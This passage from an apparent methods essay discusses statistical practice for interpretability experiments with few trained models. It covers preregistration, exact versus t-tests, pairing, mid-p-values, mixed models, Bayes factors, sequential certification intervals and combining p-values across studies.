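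The timestamp also needs protection from later changes. Asjad's registrations were entries in the project's version history, which Asjad later rewrote to tidy up the authorship. The paper discloses this and maps the old entries to the new ones, but a copy deposited with an outside archive before the run would have let readers check the dates without relying on the rewritten history.

Experiments that take little compute are easy to repeat, so the record should also state which run counts. Asjad lost some result files and had to repeat part of the study from identical inputs. Every registered verdict stayed the same, but at 12 functions the minimum detectable effect for the new functions rose from 0.039 to 0.056, and one secondary comparison was significant in only one of the two runs. A researcher free to choose between the runs could have reported the more convenient one.

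### Exploration and outside review

Many interpretability projects begin without a hypothesis. A researcher looks at which features are active and investigates whatever seems strange. Registration would only get in the way of this exploration, because nobody can specify the interesting layer or readout before looking, and existence claims about a single model often need no p-value. The problem arises when a paper reports the result of a long search with a p-value calculated as if there had been no search. Shalev Merin's table shows that exploratory and registered analyses can appear in the same paper, as long as each is labelled. Rubin notes that the distinction between them has no agreed formal definition, which is a reason to state what was fixed and when instead of relying on the labels.

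Exploration uses up units. If a team with five models explores one to choose a layer and a readout, only four remain for the test, and the smallest attainable one-sided p-value with four is 0.0625. To test five after exploring one, the team needs a sixth model. Exploring all five models on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half does not solve the problem for a claim about models, because the test uses the same five models whose peculiarities already influenced the choice of readout.

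Preregistration also does not ensure that a team's question makes sense. In both Asjad's and Reblitz-Richardson's work, only a fresh reader found the most serious errors. *Registered reports* bring in such readers early, because a journal reviews the hypotheses and methods, and agrees to publish whatever the outcome, before the team collects data. A reviewer who knew the smallest p-value the signed-rank test could produce could have corrected Asjad's rule then.

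Some interpretability researchers propose continuous, collaborative reviewing, in which reviewers audit claims against guidelines that the community keeps refining. Their motivating example is two credible papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind a model's behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that their experimental methods made the results impossible to compare. If reviewers had seen both plans in advance, they could have asked the two projects to use the same readout, and the models from both might then have served as units in a single test.

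## What can be done when only a few units are available?

Preregistration settles how a team will use its five models, but it does not increase the sample size. A team that cannot get more models can still choose a test that makes stronger assumptions, measure each model more precisely, or combine its results with those of other teams.

### Assuming a normal distribution

For direction A, the t-test's p-value of 0.0009 is far below the two-sided sign test's 0.0625 because the t-test assumes normally distributed differences. If they are normal and the true mean is zero, five values will hardly ever lie so close together and so far from zero.

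Under other distributions this happens more often. Suppose a direction raises the score by about one point in half of all models and lowers it by about one point in the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.24 around each value. The average effect is zero, but all five models' scores will move the same way one time in 16, and the t-test will then usually give a tiny p-value. A result as extreme as the one for direction A would turn up in about 4% of experiments, roughly forty times its p-value. The test's false-positive rate at the 0.05 level would still be only about 6%, so in this example it is fairly safe to call a result significant at 0.05, but not to take a p-value below 0.001 at face value.

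Five values cannot rule out such a distribution. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study of AI agents, applied a normality test to 12 groups of ten runs each. Eleven groups passed, but the paper warns that the test has little power to detect non-normality even with ten runs.

Statisticians disagree about whether to use the t-test with so few units. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, concludes that there is no objection in principle to using it with as few as two observations, but cautions about the credibility of findings from small samples. The review *Data Analyses When Sample Sizes Are Small* accepts that conventional methods are satisfactory under some conditions, but warns that skewed distributions, outliers and unequal variances can make their false-positive rates unreliable.

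The disagreement is partly about what real data look like, and there is now some evidence for training runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, used a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. The classifiers' accuracies are far from normally distributed, with a long tail of bad runs reaching 8 percentage points below the median. Knopov and Shvai repeatedly drew two groups of between 2 and 50 models and applied a t-based equivalence test, with the true difference set exactly at the equivalence margin. The false-positive rate never exceeded 5.5%.

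This reassuring result came from two groups with the same distribution, so the skew largely cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) reports a less favourable simulation, in which one algorithm's scores were normal and the other's were skewed and twice as variable. The t-test then gave about 10% false positives, even in large samples.

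Paired differences can be skewed too. Suppose a direction raises the score by almost exactly 0.1 in 90% of models and lowers it by 0.9 in the other 10%. Its average effect is zero, but 59% of samples of five include only models where the score rises, and in those samples a t-test shows a significant increase. A one-sided sign test rejects its null hypothesis just as often, but correctly, because it tests only whether rises are more common than falls. Training runs do sometimes collapse, as one of Zhang's three did on the household tasks, so a team should look for such failures in earlier work before relying on a t-test.

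*Does Financial Speech Need Continual Learning Regularization?* (2026), a speech-recognition study with five seeds per method, states that the assumption of normality matters more when the observed differences are small. This is reasonable when the question is whether a result passes the 0.05 threshold. The paper also suggests bootstrap intervals, which do not assume normality, for small samples, but the evidence on this is discouraging. Colas and colleagues found far too many false positives from bootstrap tests with fewer than about 40 seeds. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai with two runs per method, a nominal 95% interval contained the true difference only 84% of the time when seeds were the main source of variation. Intervals made by resampling only the test items, with the runs held fixed, contained it about 53% of the time regardless of the number of runs.

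When a researcher has only one benchmark score for each of two autoencoders, no exact test can compare them, so any answer depends on an assumption about how much scores vary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) estimates how far apart the two scores must be before one autoencoder can be called better. The paper uses five runs of each benchmark on one released autoencoder, with a new random seed for the evaluation each time, and sets the threshold at 2.78 × √2 × s, where s is the standard deviation of the five scores. On one probing benchmark the threshold is 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 is not evidence of a difference. The calculation assumes that the scores of other autoencoders vary as much from one evaluation to the next. This is doubtful, because on another benchmark the standard deviation was 0.005 for an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small and 0.009 for one trained on a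 Gemma model.

A team that reports a t-test should also report the exact test, so that readers can see how much of the evidence depends on assuming normality.

### Measuring the same models better

Pairing removes the variation that two conditions share. If the scores in each condition have variance σ² and the two scores from the same model have correlation r, each difference has variance

2σ²(1 − r).

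When the correlation r between paired scores is 0.9, the variance of the difference in means is a tenth of what it would be without pairing. De Winter also finds paired t-tests feasible in tiny samples if this correlation is high. If it is low, pairing reduces power. With five models per condition, the paired test estimates variation from only five differences instead of ten scores, so pairing lowers the t-test's minimum detectable effect only if r is above roughly 0.3.

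Two directions tested in the same model will usually pass that mark, but two training methods that share only a seed may not. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends analysing the difference for each seed, even with only about three seeds. But in an image-classification study that Knopov and Shvai reanalysed, two methods' scores on individual images had a correlation of 0.878 when the models shared a seed and 0.876 when they did not. This is only one example, with two seeds, but it shows why a team should check whether sharing a seed makes the results more alike.

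A continuous readout usually contains more information than a yes-or-no one. Suppose steering shifts a normally distributed refusal score slightly, and the team records only whether each score exceeds a cut-off. To match the power of using the scores themselves, the team needs about 1.6 times as many prompts if half the scores exceed the cut-off, and about three times as many if a tenth do. In an extreme case from Ferrara's introspection study, a model's yes-or-no answers never varied, but its confidence differed between interventions and sham runs. However, a continuous score can change without a meaningful change in behaviour. For example, doubling the probability of a refusal from 0.001 to 0.002 is a large change in log-odds, but no user would notice it.

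As the design effect implies, more prompts per model reduce only one part of the noise. If the true effect varies between models with variance σ_b², and single prompts vary around each model's effect with variance σ_w², then the mean over n models with m separate prompts each has variance

(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / n.

With five models, a between-model standard deviation (σ_b) of 0.2 and a within-model standard deviation (σ_w) of 1, going from 10 prompts per model to 100 lowers the standard error from 0.17 to 0.10. Going to 1,000 lowers it only to 0.091, and no number of prompts can bring it below 0.089. Differences between models and variation across prompts contribute equally to the variance at 25 prompts per model, and beyond that the differences between models contribute more. Using ten models with 100 prompts each would lower the standard error to 0.071.

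In the collection of 1,000 classifiers, the noise from having only 10,000 test images was 14% as large as the variance between runs. An unlimited test set would have reduced the standard error by at most about 7%.

The choice of task can matter more than the number of items. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 copies of the language model BERT, trained separately and fine-tuned on standard language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 0.2 percentage points on one task, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on a third. To show with 80% power that two equally good methods differ by less than one point, a team would need about five runs per method on either of the first two tasks and 636 on the third. If two readouts measure the same thing equally well, a team with few models should preregister the one that varies less between seeds.

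### Mid-p-values

An exact test is often conservative because it counts the full probability of the observed result towards the p-value. The *mid-p-value* counts only half of it:

mid-p = P(more extreme results) + ½ × P(results exactly as extreme).

For five rises out of five, the mid-p adjustment lowers the two-sided sign test's p-value from 0.0625 to 0.031. The adjustment requires no further assumptions about the data, and under the null hypothesis mid-p-values average exactly one half, as the p-values of a continuous test do.

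An exact test at the 0.05 level never gives more than 5% false positives. A test based on the mid-p-value loses that guarantee, and its rate is only close to 5% on average over different sample sizes. With five pairs, it rejects whenever all the signs agree, so its false-positive rate is 6.25%. With six pairs the rate is 3.1%, and with eight it is 7.0%, because the test also rejects when one pair differs from the rest. A team that chooses five models and the mid-p-value together should report that its test has a 6.25% false-positive rate. Nobody should switch to the mid-p-value after seeing a p-value of 0.0625.

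### Mixed models

A *mixed model* analyses every prompt but includes a separate random shift for each trained model:

score difference = average effect + shift of this model + noise of this prompt.

A mixed model estimates how much the shifts vary between models and widens the interval for the average effect accordingly. It can handle unequal numbers of prompts and include a second set of shifts for prompts shared by all the models. When each model has the same number of separate prompts, a correctly calculated mixed model normally gives the same answer as a t-test on the model averages, so it does not add units.

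The variance of the shifts is hard to estimate with few models because each model contributes only one value. Direction A's standard deviation was already uncertain by a factor of nearly three with five values. With three models, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate, even if the team knew each model's shift exactly.

The estimated variance between models can also be exactly zero. Suppose each model has ten prompts and the true variance between models is a tenth of the variance between prompts. Standard methods will then estimate zero variance between models in about 26% of experiments with five models and 39% with three. In those experiments, the analysis treats all the prompts as independent and so fails to prevent pseudoreplication.

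Software can add a second error by using the large-sample threshold of 1.96. Even if the shifts are normally distributed and measured without error, this threshold gives a false positive rate of 12% with five models and 19% with three, instead of 5%. A team with so few models should use a small-sample correction or average each model's results over the prompts and run a t-test on the averages. The t-test is easier to check.

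### Bayes factors

A *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The ratio of 32 to 1 for five rises out of five, from the discussion of Popper, is a Bayes factor for the hypothesis that the direction always raises the score against the hypothesis that a rise and a fall are equally likely.

Few people would propose that a direction never fails. If every success rate q from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of five rises is the average of q⁵ over all rates, which is 1/6. The Bayes factor is then 1/6 divided by 1/32, or about 5.3 to 1. The same data give 32 to 1 if the direction is assumed never to fail, so the Bayes factor depends heavily on what kind of effect is assumed.

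| Success rate if there is an effect | Five rises out of five | Four out of five |
|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 32 | 0 |
| always 0.9 | 18.9 | 2.1 |
| anywhere from 0.5 to 1, equally likely | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| anywhere from 0 to 1, equally likely | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| always 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

With five models, the likelihood ratio against chance cannot exceed 32 to 1, whatever success rate we assume. The smallest p-value a one-sided sign test can give is the inverse, 1/32.

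Calculating the probability that the direction works requires a second assumption, about how often such directions work. If one in ten works, a Bayes factor of 32 gives a probability of 78%, and a Bayes factor of 5.3 gives 37%.

Bayes factors can also favour the null hypothesis, which p-values cannot. Direction B raised the score in three models out of five. If the alternative hypothesis treats all success rates as equally likely, this result favours "no effect" by 1.9 to 1, which is almost no evidence either way. A team that uses a Bayes factor should fix the assumed distribution of success rates in advance and also report the result for two or three other reasonable distributions.

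### Intervals that stay valid while data accumulate

If the null hypothesis leaves no values unknown, as when it sets the success rate at exactly one half, the team can check a Bayes factor after every model and stop when it likes. When the null hypothesis is true, the Bayes factor reaches 20 at any point in at most 5% of experiments, provided the team chose the alternative's distribution of success rates in advance. If that distribution makes all success rates equally likely, the Bayes factor needs eight rises in a row to reach 20, whereas a one-sided sign test with a fixed sample size needs five to reach p < 0.05.

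Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, builds on the same principle for scores between 0 and 1. Its simpler version starts from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the mean of n independent scores lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 trials and δ = 0.05, that is 0.030. This holds for one look at a planned sample size. To allow a look after every trial, the method gives the n-th look an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²). These allowances add up to δ over all possible looks, so the chance that the interval ever misses the true mean is at most 5%. At 2,000 trials the half-width is now 0.070, so permission to look at any time has more than doubled it.

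The second version gives a much narrower interval when the scores vary little. For each candidate value c of the mean, the researcher imagines a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below c. Each trial multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(score − c), where λ depends only on earlier trials. If c is the true mean, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The interval contains every value of c for which the gambler has not reached 20 dollars.

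Asiaee tested both versions on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The explanation under test was a reduced network that kept some of the 512 units in one layer. In both networks, each trial swapped some of the retained units' activations for those from another image, then checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. With a 10% chance of swapping each unit, the best reduction to 256 units agreed with the original 99% of the time. The betting version certified agreement of at least 90% after 64 trials, and the simpler version after 1,141. With a 50% chance, the same reduction agreed only 69% of the time, and no reduction reached 90%.

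The second experiment used GPT-2 small on indirect-object identification, the task of working out who receives an object. It measured how much of the correct behaviour returned after restoring the activations of a circuit's attention heads in a corrupted prompt. A 13-head circuit recovered 97% on average. The betting version certified an average of at least 90% after 102 trials, compared with 1,875 for the simpler version. With three heads alone, certification took 110 trials.

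These guarantees cover the stated distributions of prompts and interventions for one trained network, but not a second network with a different seed. Asiaee also notes that they cannot establish that the score captures the mechanism of interest. Using trained models as the trials would be valid but rarely practical. Five models give a half-width of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.61 for a single planned look. With the betting version, certifying 90% agreement took 64 trials even for an explanation identical to the original network.

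### What a certificate costs

How many trials a claim needs depends on how close it is to being false. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove a lower bound for any method that asserts false claims with probability at most α and is sure to assert the true claim eventually. On average it needs at least

ln(1/α) / D

trials, where D measures how much evidence one trial provides, on average, against the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. If the claim is that an intervention succeeds more often than a threshold τ, and its true success rate is q, then

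D = q ln(q/τ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − τ)).

For a threshold of 90% and α = 0.05, the bound is about 180 trials if the true rate is 95%, 1,260 if it is 92% and 5,230 if it is 91%. Halving a small gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the bound.

The same formula applies when each trial is a trained model. If a direction raises the score in 90% of all models, a team needs to test at least eight models on average to certify that it does so in more than half.

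He and colleagues tested the theory on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Their claims had the form "at most k attention heads are enough", meaning that swapping in those heads' activations from another prompt changes the answer accordingly more often than a set threshold. For each model and task, they searched for candidate sets of heads, estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot of 2,000 or 4,000 prompt pairs, and simulated the certification 400 times from those estimates. They registered each claim with an 80% prediction interval for the number of interventions needed to certify it, before running the certification on new prompts. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim, and 89% of the intervention counts fell inside their prediction intervals.

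The success rate of 220 out of 223 applies only to claims that already looked true and feasible to test, because the team ran only those whose predicted resource use was within its limit. The accuracy of those predictions is more informative, as is a comparison with the common practice of testing many candidate circuits on the same prompts and reporting whether the best one passes. In six GPT-2 models, that practice accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted none in 3,600 attempts.

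Pilots predict the required sample size much less accurately with a handful of training runs than with thousands of prompts. Knopov and Shvai simulated a pilot of five runs per method on the 1,000 classifiers, used its standard deviation to choose a sample size for 80% power, and then drew new runs. Two-thirds of the pilots gave too small a sample, and the actual power was 60% to 66%, partly because even ten pilot runs have a 60% chance of missing the worst 5% of seeds. Planning with an upper confidence bound for the variance raised the power to about 80%, but required about 50% more runs, counting the pilot.

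### Combining studies

If two teams test the same prediction on different models, *Fisher's method* combines their p-values. It calculates

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k)

and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For two studies with product P = p₁p₂, the combined p-value is P(1 − ln P). If each team finds five rises out of five, each one-sided p-value is 0.031 and the combined value is 0.0077.

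The method needs only the p-values, so the studies can use different scores and scales. It assumes that the p-values are independent and that no team has withheld a disappointing one. It is also conservative when the p-values come from exact tests on small samples. If the two teams used comparable measures, a single sign test on all ten models would give a p-value of 0.00098.

Combining p-values instead of raw results loses information, which can change whether a result is significant. *RealGuard* (2026), a study of training safety classifiers, trained three runs at each of three model sizes, and all nine beat an earlier system's score at the same size. T-tests that treated the earlier score as a fixed number gave p-values between 0.004 and 0.006 at the three sizes. But each earlier score comes from only one trained model. If the two methods were equally good, the earlier model would be the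 worst of the four at a given size with probability 1/4. Combining three p-values of 1/4 with Fisher's method gives 0.22, whereas the probability that the earlier model is the worst at all three sizes is 1/64, or 0.016. Teams that share their raw results can calculate this probability directly, so sharing raw results is better than sharing p-values.

A small combined p-value shows only that at least one study found a real effect. Combining p-values of 0.001 and 0.5 gives 0.004, even though the second study found nothing. The p-values should also be one-sided in the same direction, because two-sided p-values ignore direction, and five rises and five falls would be combined as if they agreed.

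Pooling makes most sense when the models could plausibly share a mechanism. Models that behave alike may have different mechanisms, and a correct average over them can then fail to describe any of them. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to perfect accuracy on one task, and the smallest sufficient circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In one family of language models, recalling a country's capital took two attention heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both the next smaller and the next larger model.

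Repeating an experiment on the same checkpoint (one saved set of trained weights) does not add a unit for a claim about models. It can expose a programming error or a dependence on particular prompts, but every repetition includes whatever is unusual about that checkpoint. For example, He and colleagues found that GPT-2 small needs three heads to reach a 90% success rate on indirect-object identification. Two heads were enough in each of five models with the same architecture but a different training recipe and different seeds. Repeating the experiment on GPT-2 small would not have revealed this difference. The difference may come from the recipe rather than the seed, since only one model was trained with the original recipe.

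All five of those models needed no more than two heads, which supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 55% of models trained with the same recipe do too. The five models were already public, as were the 25 copies of BERT and the 1,000 image classifiers. A team whose question fits such a collection can add units without training anything.

### A model report

For direction A, a complete report needs only a few sentences:

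> The unit of analysis is the trained model (n = 5), and the models share a training recipe and differ only in their seed. Direction A raised the behaviour score more than a random direction did in all five models, by 0.96 points on average (95% t-interval 0.66 to 1.26, assuming normally distributed differences). The two-sided sign test gives p = 0.0625, the smallest possible with five pairs, and the t-test gives p = 0.0009. Based on the observed standard deviation of 0.24, the t-test had 80% power to detect an average difference of about 0.4 points. The result applies to models from this recipe and to prompts like those tested, and provides no evidence about other recipes or model families.
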